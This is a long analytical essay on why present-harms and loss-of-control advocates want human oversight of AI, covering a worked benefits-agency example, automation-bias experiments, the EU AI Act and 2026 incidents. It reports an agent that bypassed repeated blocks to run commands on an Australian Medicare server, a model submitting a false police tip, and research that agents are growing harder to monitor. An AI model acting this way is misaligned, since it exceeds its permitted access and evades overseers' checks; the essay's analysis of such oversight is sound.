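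The two sets of reasons overlap most on responsibility. According to the declaration, companies must not use AI as a shield against liability, and after a harm people should be able to find out why it happened and who is responsible. A civil rights lawyer could have written either principle. But none of the 33 principles mentions bias or discrimination, though they cover family bonds, chatbot addiction and legal personhood for AI. The omission shows that people can write a long, serious document about human control without bringing up discrimination. It doesn't show that the signatories don't care about it, since they endorse only the spirit of a text meant for a very broad coalition.

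The table separates sudden from gradual loss of control, because the two call for quite different overseers.

| | Present harms | Loss of control: a misaligned system | Loss of control: gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is overseen** | Decisions about individuals, and the pattern of decisions across groups | An AI model or agent, including in tests and inside the company that made it | An institution's dependence on AI |
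| **Who oversees** | A caseworker, doctor or other competent person; auditors and courts for patterns | The developer's staff, independent evaluators, a regulator | Staff who can still do the work themselves; voters and legislators |
| **When** | Before a decision takes effect or on appeal, with periodic audits | Before development and release, then for as long as the system runs | Before a handover of work, then for as long as it lasts |
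| **What counts as failure** | A wrong, discriminatory or unexplained decision, or one that nobody answers for | The system acts against its developers' intentions, and nobody notices or can stop it | People can no longer do the work, refuse to cooperate or take the decision back |
| **What remedy follows** | Reversal, an explanation, compensation, changes to a biased system | Restriction, retraining, shutdown, a halt to development | Keeping or rebuilding human staff, returning decisions to people, limits on further handovers |

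The third column has more in common with the first than with the second, because the first and third concern the same offices and often the same employees. A present-harms advocate and someone worried about gradual disempowerment might both want to keep experienced caseworkers in a benefits agency, and an engineer with a shutdown button would do little to help either of them.

### An invented benefits agency

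In this invented example, an agency uses AI to decide 100,000 claims a year, half from group A and half from group B. The AI wrongly denies 4 percent of A's claims (2,000) and 8 percent of B's (4,000), for a total of 6,000 wrongful denials.

The agency has 200,000 minutes (about 3,333 hours) a year for human oversight. It can either spend two minutes looking at every file or have caseworkers fully rework a random 5 percent, taking 40 minutes to decide each claim from scratch. In this example, a full rework always reaches the right answer.

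The rework covers 5,000 files, about 2,500 from each group, and corrects about 300 wrongful denials, 100 in A and 200 in B. The quick look corrects 6,000 × *c*, where *c* is the share of errors that the reviewers catch, so it corrects more than the rework whenever *c* is above 5 percent. At 10 percent it corrects 600, and at 30 percent, 1,800. Five percent sounds easy to exceed, but whether hurried reviewers do so depends on how well they resist automation bias.

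The rework is much better at exposing discrimination. Chance would typically shift the gap between the two groups' error counts by about 17, so a gap of 100 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The quick look also leaves a record of corrections, but that record may be misleading. If reviewers catch 10 percent of the errors in each group, they correct 200 in A and 400 in B, and the disparity is visible. But if they catch 20 percent of A's errors and only 5 percent of B's, perhaps because B's files are harder to follow, they correct 400 in A and 200 in B, and the agency may conclude that A is the group with the problem. The agency can't tell which situation it is in, because nobody has counted the errors the reviewers missed.

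Exposing the disparity is most useful if the agency then repairs the system. If the agency brings B's error rate down to 4 percent, the AI makes 4,000 wrongful denials the next year. The rework corrects about 200 of these and leaves 3,800. Without the repair, the quick look would have to catch about 37 percent of all errors to leave that few. But the rework does not compel the agency to repair anything, which is one reason present-harms advocates ask for a right to sue.

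The other present-harms reasons favour the quick look. It gives every claimant an official who has at least opened the file and can put their name to the decision. Under the rework, 95,000 claimants get no human attention, including about 5,700 whom the AI has wrongly denied. A useful finding about the system's average behaviour does little for them. It is doubtful that two minutes is enough to respect anyone's dignity, but it is better than no attention at all.

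For loss-of-control advocates, the rework is clearly better because it keeps caseworkers in practice and produces independent answers to compare with the AI's. But it preserves little skill. The 3,333 hours amount to roughly two full-time jobs, while deciding all 100,000 claims by hand at 40 minutes each would take about forty. If the agency had to switch the system off, two experts could train replacements but could not handle all the claims themselves. The agency would do better to spread the hours over forty employees, each doing about two weeks of rework a year. Neither design gives anyone the power to suspend the system, although the rework would provide evidence for doing so.

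The agency could also split the hours. A 1 percent rework takes 667 hours and would find, on average, about 20 errors in A and 40 in B. If the two error rates were the same, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. The remaining hours would still allow 96 seconds for every file. So exposing a disparity this large takes fairly few hours, and the present-harms advocate need not give up the quick look to get it. Reworking the other 4 percent would mainly give the staff practice (and make smaller disparities detectable), so the two groups would probably argue over those hours.

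### Where the reasons conflict

Roytburg and Miller see the two perspectives as complementary, arguing that a truly safe system must be just and that a just system must be robust and controllable. This is an attractive ideal, but it is too optimistic as a description of what overseers do, because a system can fully address one group's reasons for wanting oversight and fail to address the other's.

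A fair and accurate system may still disempower people. Suppose the invented agency improves its AI until it makes mistakes in only 1 percent of claims, equally in both groups, while caseworkers deciding on their own make mistakes in 3 percent. Concerns about error and discrimination are now reasons to let the AI decide. The argument from lost skill grows stronger, because an agency with such good software has little reason to keep its caseworkers. If it hands 10,000 claims back to them to keep them in practice, they make 300 mistakes where the AI would have made 100. Those 200 extra mistakes would help preserve an ability that society might need later, but someone who represents benefit claimants could reasonably object. Full rework of a sample costs money but avoids most of this conflict, since caseworkers can practise on a claim without their mistakes automatically replacing the AI's decision.

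A controllable system may still discriminate. In the original example, the agency could have an excellent stop button, complete logs and a model that never resists correction, while the AI kept denying B's claims at twice A's rate. People with the power to change a system may not notice the problem or may not care. Stopping the AI can also hurt claimants. If the agency stops it after cutting staff, thousands of people will wait months for money they need for rent, so a present-harms advocate may prefer to keep a flawed system running while it is repaired. A loss-of-control advocate who suspected that the system was deceiving its overseers would want to halt it anyway.

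The most serious conflict arises when people control a system well and use it badly. If police use face recognition against demonstrators, and the system already does what the police want, giving them more control over it does not help the demonstrators. Similarly, human review does not protect workers if an employer uses scheduling software to punish them for joining a union and a manager reviews and approves every shift. The human overseer is then part of the harm, and may also make the system's use look respectable. Present-harms advocates often want to ban such uses.

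Some loss-of-control advocates recognise this danger. The Future of Life Institute's declaration opposes concentrated power and AI that serves authoritarian interests or curtails freedom of speech and association. Gradual disempowerment also gives them a reason to worry about a government that no longer needs willing police officers. But a law that requires only "human control" doesn't specify which humans have control, and that may be all that matters to a demonstrator or a warehouse worker.

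### Two incidents in 2026

Despite these conflicts, the two concerns may still be converging as companies use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example on the internet) on real websites. If so, some events should alarm both groups, each for its own reasons. A joint defence of oversight laws would also be easier if the same overseer could have prevented those events.

The larger incident happened in Australia on 18 June, or early on 19 June Australian time, when an OpenAI research team was using an internal model to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. There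 it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. In *Press conference* (2026), Australia's Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met repeated blocks and found a way around them.

The direct harm was small. Acting Prime Minister Richard Marles said the material was aggregated statistics and the agent had accessed no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

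The Philadelphia incident began on 18 July, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form to suggest that it might know something about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

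Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four types of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. The company attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. That description fits the Medicare agent very well but the false tip less obviously, because a model told to perform tasks on random pages might fill in a form without getting around any restriction. The people who designed the exercise may be as much to blame as the model.

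Each incident gave loss-of-control advocates a concrete example. In Australia, an agent tried to get around a refusal, and its developer did not notice at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost two months later, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. Ax Sharma, a security researcher quoted by Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, warned that if a leading laboratory cannot see its agent probing someone else's system in real time, other organisations should assume that they can't either. This is better evidence than a thought experiment that AI might evade restrictions without malicious orders, though the behaviour is far from that of a system that seeks power.

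Present-harms advocates have a more hypothetical case. Neither agent refused anyone a benefit or discriminated against a group, and there is no evidence that either harmed a particular person. But both reached public services where such harm is easy to imagine. An agent using the same technique on a less secure server might have read patients' records. A more plausible tip might have sent detectives to question an innocent person, or given a grieving family false hope. Philadelphia's police similarly said in their statement, quoted by Fortune, that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

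The incidents fit the claim of convergence less well when it comes to the overseer. The Medicare breach involved no decision about a person for a caseworker to review, and no one could have watched billions of runs individually. Overseeing them required automated monitoring and someone with the authority to act on an alarm, which is system-level oversight. In Philadelphia, a person who had to approve each form before the model submitted it could have stopped the false tip, and an experienced detective might have caught it after receiving it. Approving each form comes close to decision-level oversight and would serve both groups, although it would become expensive if agents sent millions of forms a day.

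The remedies also focused on developers. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian parliamentarians and described new internal measures, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The Australian government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Albanese told reporters that "humans must remain in control", wording similar to that of the Future of Life Institute's declaration.

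His most specific complaint was about the delay. OpenAI took 83 days after the breach to notify the agency that runs the portal, and did so by writing to an address for tip-offs from the public. Its own security team had documented the breach at least 29 days before that. Anthropic took 81 days to notify the Philadelphia police. New Australian laws may oblige AI companies to report such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Both groups have good reason to want such a duty, because people cannot contest a harm they have never heard of, and a regulator cannot restrain an agent if only its developer knows how it behaves.

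## Does human oversight work well enough to be worth defending?

Most arguments for human oversight depend on the overseer being able to do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that policymakers had taken this ability for granted. Green shares the concerns of present-harms advocates, so supporters of oversight laws can't dismiss him as a spokesman for industry.

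According to the research he reviewed, people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong, and when they override it they often make its decisions less accurate or less fair. Oversight policies can also cause harm. An agency that can point to a human reviewer finds it easier to justify a faulty or controversial system, and the public feels safer than it is. If the system hurts someone, the official who approved the decision tends to get the blame, rather than the vendor or the managers who bought the software.

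Regulators have long known about part of this problem. EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which an organisation might try to get around by employing someone to approve every decision. Guidance from European regulators therefore requires more than a "token gesture" of human involvement. Green doubts that this helps much, because telling people to oversee a system meaningfully does not make them able to. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an op-ed in which he warned against treating even "meaningful" involvement as an antidote.

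He would put most of the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for one and that evidence supports its proposed human oversight. The public would then review the agency's case and approve or reject it. Some uses would be rejected, and the agency could not go ahead with them.

Green's argument is most convincing when an agency adopts a bad system because of the promise of human review. It is weaker when the agency would have bought the system anyway, because removing the duty to review would then leave the system in use with nobody checking it.

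### What the human is there to do

Whether oversight "works" also depends on what the overseer is meant to do, which legislators rarely specify. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine possible roles. A person may be there to correct errors and biases, to take over in an emergency, to give reasons for a decision, to treat the affected person with dignity, or to be accountable. The human may also slow the process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or help users deal with the system. In a "stand-in" role, the human merely shows that somebody has done something about the risk. The three law professors suspect that many overseers now have this role.

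A human reviewer can fail in one of these roles and still succeed in another. A doctor who never catches an error may still explain a refusal kindly, and a clerk who adds two days to every automated eviction notice may give tenants time to find a lawyer. Experiments on automation bias mostly test the corrective role, so a poor result does not show that human reviewers are useless in the others.

Crootof and her colleagues disagree with one another about how far to trust algorithms, and they take no position on whether machines should make any particular decision. But they agree that legislators make a mistake when they add a person because people handle context better than algorithms, and expect to get the strengths of both. The combination has weaknesses of its own. For example, it often requires people to stay vigilant while almost nothing happens, which people are known to be bad at.

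A 2017 collision at sea shows how badly human oversight can fail. The captain of the destroyer USS *John McCain* had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer control of the steering without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was in tiny type. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

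Crootof and colleagues also describe a case in which human review seems to have helped. Michigan used software called MIDAS to detect unemployment-insurance fraud. The software flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes those people often did not check, and began taking their wages and tax refunds if they failed to answer. An audit found that 93 percent of the accusations made without human review were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed.

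The comparison probably overstates how much the reviewers helped. Suppose they had received the same mix of accusations, 93 false and 7 true in every hundred, and had thrown out only false ones. To bring the error rate down to 44 percent, they would have had to catch about 94 percent of the false accusations. That would be remarkable for officials who still let through accusations that were nearly half wrong, so the reviewed cases were probably different from the start. The audit is good evidence that MIDAS should not have run alone, but it doesn't measure how much a reviewer adds.

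### Experiments with reviewers

European Commission researchers ran one of the larger experiments on whether human review prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to "hire" or "lend" to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked an applicant who had done well.

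The researchers assigned 460 participants to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to receive advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants could see how much weight the AI gave to each characteristic. The researchers also told those advised by the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

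Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. When deciding alone, they had favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences still influenced their choices with either AI.

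Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely above chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was aversion to the algorithm, not automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI completely, including the discriminatory one. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve oversight by paying reviewers for good results, because the most profitable choice may also be the discriminatory one.

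The finding also exposes a gap in the EU's approach. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers probably have others. A German recruiter who prefers German applicants, for example, has a different bias, and a reminder not to trust the computer too much might even make it worse.

Other research finds the more familiar kind of over-reliance, in which people leave an AI's mistakes uncorrected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of effort matters for offices where approving a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification.

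Other evidence suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias when the task is realistic. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks that suited their jobs. Where experts on realistic tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker. The survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the exact counts are unreliable, but the pattern is plausible because people who know the work and care about the result check more carefully.

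This should encourage supporters of California's health-insurance law, which gives the decision to a clinician with relevant expertise. It is less encouraging for a benefits agency, where a caseworker with two minutes per file may know the work well but still have the same incentives as an online worker paid by the task.

Better information may also help. In a parole experiment reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made fairer decisions when they received explanations that dealt with fairness. The experimenters varied the offender's sex and race, among other things, and measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. Participants did not have a parole board's caseload or have to answer for the decision if a released prisoner reoffended, so it is hard to know how much explanations would improve real parole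 decisions.

There is little evidence that merely requiring a person to oversee the software works, especially as a way to prevent discrimination, although the experiments do not show that human review fails in general. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, changing the AI, which is system-level oversight, reduced gender bias more than asking a professional to oversee it.

### Advanced AI is becoming harder to monitor

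Advocates who worry about loss of control face a version of Green's problem that may get worse with each generation of models. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before their release, published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which forecasts how oversight might deteriorate. The paper, based partly on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards.

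By December the institute had test results to compare with the forecast. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. While testing frontier models, the researchers tracked the properties that make this possible. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

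Taylor and colleagues found that the conditions oversight depends on are getting worse, though this doesn't mean that monitoring has already failed. The trend matters because developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended, and they need oversight to catch the cases where they don't.

The finding also changes what "human oversight" means for such systems. Taylor and colleagues note that developers now commonly use another language model as the monitor, because agents carry out long tasks with growing autonomy. The human often sees only what the monitor flags. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of older automated systems, such as those in aviation, show that people overlook problems the system fails to flag. An engineer who reviews alerts may therefore be as poorly placed to oversee the system as Green's caseworker, even with full authority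 to shut the model down.

However, an agency can give a caseworker more time, better training and a clearer file, and the benefits software will not become harder to check in the meantime. An AI developer could improve its human reviewers every year and still fall behind if its models became harder to monitor faster than the reviewers improved. An oversight duty that was adequate when a legislature passed it might then be inadequate a few years later, even if no one had broken or amended the law.

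### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, a US airstrike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that at least 123 children were killed. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The EU's AI Act does not cover military AI, but people on both sides of the oversight debate can see this case as an example of what they fear most.

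US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled intelligence platform. By March, a Ukrainian drone developer had argued in Military Times that the deadly strike on a school in Iran exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

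The most detailed account of what went wrong comes from US officials who spoke to the American press, as summarised by the Chinese outlet Phoenix in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The US had identified the site as military years earlier, but commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, allegedly relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

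In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. That would not rule out over-reliance on the software, though people sometimes treat it as an answer to that allegation. If the officials' account is right, a person may have approved the strike while assuming the software had checked something it was never meant to check.

Much of this remains unproven. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but by late October the Pentagon had not published its findings. The public does not know who approved the target, what that person saw, how long they had, or whether they would have chosen the same site without Maven. Petraeus was stating a belief, and the allegation of over-reliance comes from officials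 whose institution is under scrutiny, some of whom might benefit from blaming software.

There is better evidence for the outdated intelligence than for the claim about AI, and outdated intelligence could have misled a careful human working without AI. A second reviewer looking at the same file would not have found the analysts' 2019 note. Connecting the two databases would probably have helped more, and Green favours this kind of institutional repair over adding another human.

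### Bans on uses or limits on capability

Both groups have good reason to oppose token oversight. Present-harms advocates fear that it will make discriminatory systems look acceptable. People worried about a sudden loss of control fear that a legislature will count an overseer who can't detect an AI's misbehaviour as a safeguard. For those worried about gradual disempowerment, token overseers hide the shift of decisions from people to software, because the organisation still has a person in every role long after the shift has begun.

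Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy, from the White House's national framework to state bills. A coalition of AI ethics and AI safety advocates may therefore find a human-oversight mandate fairly easy to win, because promising one requires little of a government.

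If both groups reject token oversight, they may still want different replacements. A present-harms advocate who agrees with Green will want to ban uses where people can't oversee the system well enough, perhaps including predictive policing or face recognition on crowds. A loss-of-control advocate who reads the AI Security Institute's findings may prefer to limit the systems themselves, by stopping developers from building or releasing models too capable for anyone to monitor. The findings alone don't establish that such limits are necessary, since better monitoring might be enough.

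Neither group's remedy does much about the other group's concerns. Police can run face recognition without a frontier model, so a limit on capability would not affect it. Such a limit also might not have saved the school in Minab, where the reported failures were old data and misplaced trust. A list of forbidden uses would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI's agent was researching public spending, which nobody would think to forbid.

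This makes it easy for legislators to refuse the ban and the limit and offer both groups a human in the loop as a compromise. The groups would do better to agree beforehand on what they will not accept. They could insist, for instance, that nobody may rely on a human safeguard without evidence that it works. Green's proposal already contains this condition for public agencies, and the Future of Life Institute's call for independent reviewers who can prohibit a system has a similar logic.

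### The case for imperfect oversight

Supporters of existing mandates can reply that requiring an overseer, even a mediocre one, makes it easier to hold companies liable. If a statute requires a competent person with authority to override the system, a claimant's lawyer can ask who that person was, what training they had and how often they disagreed with the software. A company without a good answer has broken a specific duty. Without the mandate, the lawyer might have to prove that the algorithm was defective, which is much harder for someone who has never seen it.

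Oversight may also support kinds of fairness that error rates don't measure. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as dimensions of fairness, alongside non-discrimination. A reviewer who fails to reduce bias might still provide accountability and empathy.

The history of MIDAS partly supports the reply. After a class action, Michigan agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud. Given the audit's 44 percent figure, that commitment could not have been enough by itself, but the people the software had accused were surely better off with it than with the original system.

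The promise that human oversight makes someone responsible needs qualifying. Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold the human responsible if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Otherwise the person becomes what other scholars have called a "liability sponge", who takes the blame while those who designed or bought the system avoid it. The captain of the *John McCain* is an example. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a technical analysis of how such arrangements fail. It finds that many failures are outside the human's control, and argues that the law should assign responsibility accordingly rather than make the human a scapegoat.

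The Minab strike suggests that a human in the loop may not even produce a scapegoat. Petraeus believes a person made the decision, but nobody has publicly identified that person, and by September the US had not publicly accepted responsibility. A legal basis for holding someone responsible is useful only to people who can obtain the records and bring a case.

So the reply is a good argument against repealing an oversight duty when the system will stay in use anyway, but a poor one for accepting a new system because it comes with an overseer. Present-harms and loss-of-control advocates could consistently defend a weak mandate in the first situation and reject it in the second, as long as they say openly that they are defending it as a way to hold organisations to account, not as a proven way to catch mistakes.

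## Did the two groups cooperate when the EU's AI rules were written?

The two groups lobbied separately for most of the time the EU was writing its AI rules, though they sometimes asked for the same clause. The clearest case of cooperation came in March 2025, after the AI Act had become law, when experts were finishing a detailed code for the most advanced models.

### The 2021 consultation

The European Commission published its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021 and invited comments. The proposal already contained an article on human oversight, so neither group had to campaign for one, and their public demands were mostly about other parts of the law.

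In its *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), EDRi welcomed the proposal but doubted that it did enough to protect fundamental rights or to deal with wider structural and political problems. The submission built on an earlier campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance.

On the loss-of-control side, the Future of Life Institute wanted a ban on AI manipulation that harms fundamental rights or seriously distorts people's decisions, according to its *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021). It also wanted providers to consider harm to society that violates no individual's rights, and it wanted the law to cover all of a system's risks instead of classifying the system by a single use. *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021) welcomed the proposal on behalf of Cambridge researchers who study existential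 risk. Two of the six people who wrote it, Jess Whittlestone and Matthijs Maas, had already co-written papers on bridging the divide.

This is not enough evidence to credit either group with the oversight duty in Article 14. But it shows that a leading organisation focused on loss of control of AI used fundamental-rights arguments from the start, so the two groups could easily end up wanting the same amendments.

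### Closing the gap for general-purpose AI

The two groups soon cooperated. The Commission had classified AI systems by their intended use, so a system with no specific intended use would automatically not count as high-risk. The developer of a model like the one behind ChatGPT would have had few duties, and most of the responsibility would have fallen on the bank or hospital that built a product on it.

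The Future of Life Institute took up this problem early. Its paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) reports that the Slovenian government added a draft article on general-purpose systems while it chaired the Council of member states, and that the French government was considering where to put it. In a companion paper (2022), the institute argued that one flaw in a general-purpose system could spread to every product built on it. Its example, which an advocate focused on present harms could also have used, was a system in which researchers had found anti-Muslim bias. The bias might turn up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, and small companies would discover it only when they tried the system out.

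In April 2023, a few weeks after the quarrel over the pause letter, eight researchers published a brief asking for much the same result. They included Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of DAIR, and Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation. Another 57 people and organisations signed it. The researchers argued that some risks come from the training data and design choices, so a company that builds an application on the finished model cannot remove them. They therefore wanted the original developer to have duties throughout the model's life and to be unable to escape them with a standard disclaimer. They also wanted a definition that covered more than chatbots, and warned that narrow tests could turn scrutiny into a box-ticking exercise.

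The groups' reasons differed, though less than their missions would suggest. The Future of Life Institute wanted a law that could cope with rapid progress, while the brief was meant to make companies answer for harm they were already doing. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, cited Gebru's view that people should focus on regulation and not be "distracted by hype", a remark probably aimed in part at the pause letter.

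By the summer of 2023, the two sides were giving negotiators very similar advice. In July, Future of Life Institute (2023) published recommendations on the definition of general-purpose AI, duties along the value chain (everyone from the model's developer to the final user), third-party assessment, loopholes and a European AI Office. In August, Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023) called for duties on original developers, no disclaimer loophole, properly independent experts and a well-resourced AI Office.

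The two groups seem to have lobbied in parallel. These documents show no sign that they coordinated, and several of the people involved had just been attacking each other in public. The result resembles the incompletely theorised agreement that Stix and Maas recommend, except that nobody made an agreement. It is hard to say how much either side's lobbying mattered, because the release of ChatGPT had given legislators a strong reason of their own to act. The European Parliament's version of the Act, adopted in June 2023, included rules for what it called foundation models.

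### Two separate fights in late 2023

Those rules were nearly dropped in the final negotiations. In November France, supported by Germany and Italy, opposed binding rules for foundation models. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) described the campaign to save them. Control AI, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful AI, published a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. More than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models, and more than 80 percent wanted companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damage. Atomium, which works on science, media and democracy, sent the three governments an open letter arguing that self-regulation would put human rights at risk.

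Present-harms groups took part in this fight too. In *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023), AlgorithmWatch called it reckless to let the Act collapse over foundation models. But it also objected to a compromise proposed by Spain, then chairing the Council, that would have placed stricter duties only on "high-impact" models, identified by their training data, complexity and performance. AlgorithmWatch replied that these criteria describe a model rather than its effects on society, and that an ill-intentioned person can do a lot of harm with an average model. It added that concentrating on future, more powerful models diverted attention from privacy violations, entrenched inequality and the exploitation of data workers. A very similar argument followed sixteen months later.

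Most rights groups put their final effort into another part of the law. On 8 December, as negotiators were trying to finish, 70 organisations and 34 individuals signed Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023). Governments wanted to let police use predictive policing, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, and to exempt police and migration authorities from transparency rules. The signatories asked negotiators not to trade away people's rights. They did not mention foundation models, and neither the Future of Life Institute nor The Future Society signed.

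This division of labour was understandable, since small organisations cannot fight over everything at once, but it was risky. Governments that wanted fewer limits on the police could offer concessions on foundation models, or the reverse, and face different critics each time. There is no proof that they made such a trade, though the Act did keep binding duties for general-purpose models while giving the police an exception from the two-person check on biometric matches.

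### Four risks in, the rest optional

The Act left much of the detail about general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice. Following the Code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. The Code's safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The chapter provides system-level oversight but does not give anyone the right to have a person review a decision.

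Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. Several people in charge of the safety chapter came from the AI safety field. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the final text, they included the co-founder of the UK's AI Security Institute, one of its early staff members and a researcher from GovAI, a British institute that studies AI governance. Yoshua Bengio, who had argued in the 2023 debate that AI could pose an existential risk, was another. The safety camp was not alone in leading the process, since Marietje Schaake, who chaired the working group on governance, had signed the December 2023 letter against police AI.

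The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared on 11 March. It named four risks that every provider of such a model must assess:

- large-scale cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control, meaning that people cannot oversee and control an autonomous model.

The previous draft called the last of these "loss of human oversight". The drafters changed it back to "loss of control" after commenters said the original name was clearer.

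The drafters put discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent on a second list, of risks "for potential consideration". A provider had to assess one of these only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". For the four named risks, which included loss of control, providers also had to define levels of danger, called risk tiers, and decide in advance which level was unacceptable. Tiers were optional for the risks on the second list, such as discrimination.

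Accounts differ on when the drafters took discrimination off the compulsory list of risks and made it optional. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, date the change to the second draft. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, date it to the third. The later date fits better with the drafters' note that they had removed some risks from the main list.

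### What "high-impact capabilities" meant

The drafters had a legal argument for their choice. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The drafters treated this specificity as a condition that every systemic risk must meet. On this reading, sexism is not specific to the most advanced models, because a small, outdated model can write a sexist job advertisement. The ability to run a sophisticated cyberattack without human help might be specific to them.

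They added that some of the risks they had moved were serious but that other laws dealt with them better. They named the Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and two laws on large online companies, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

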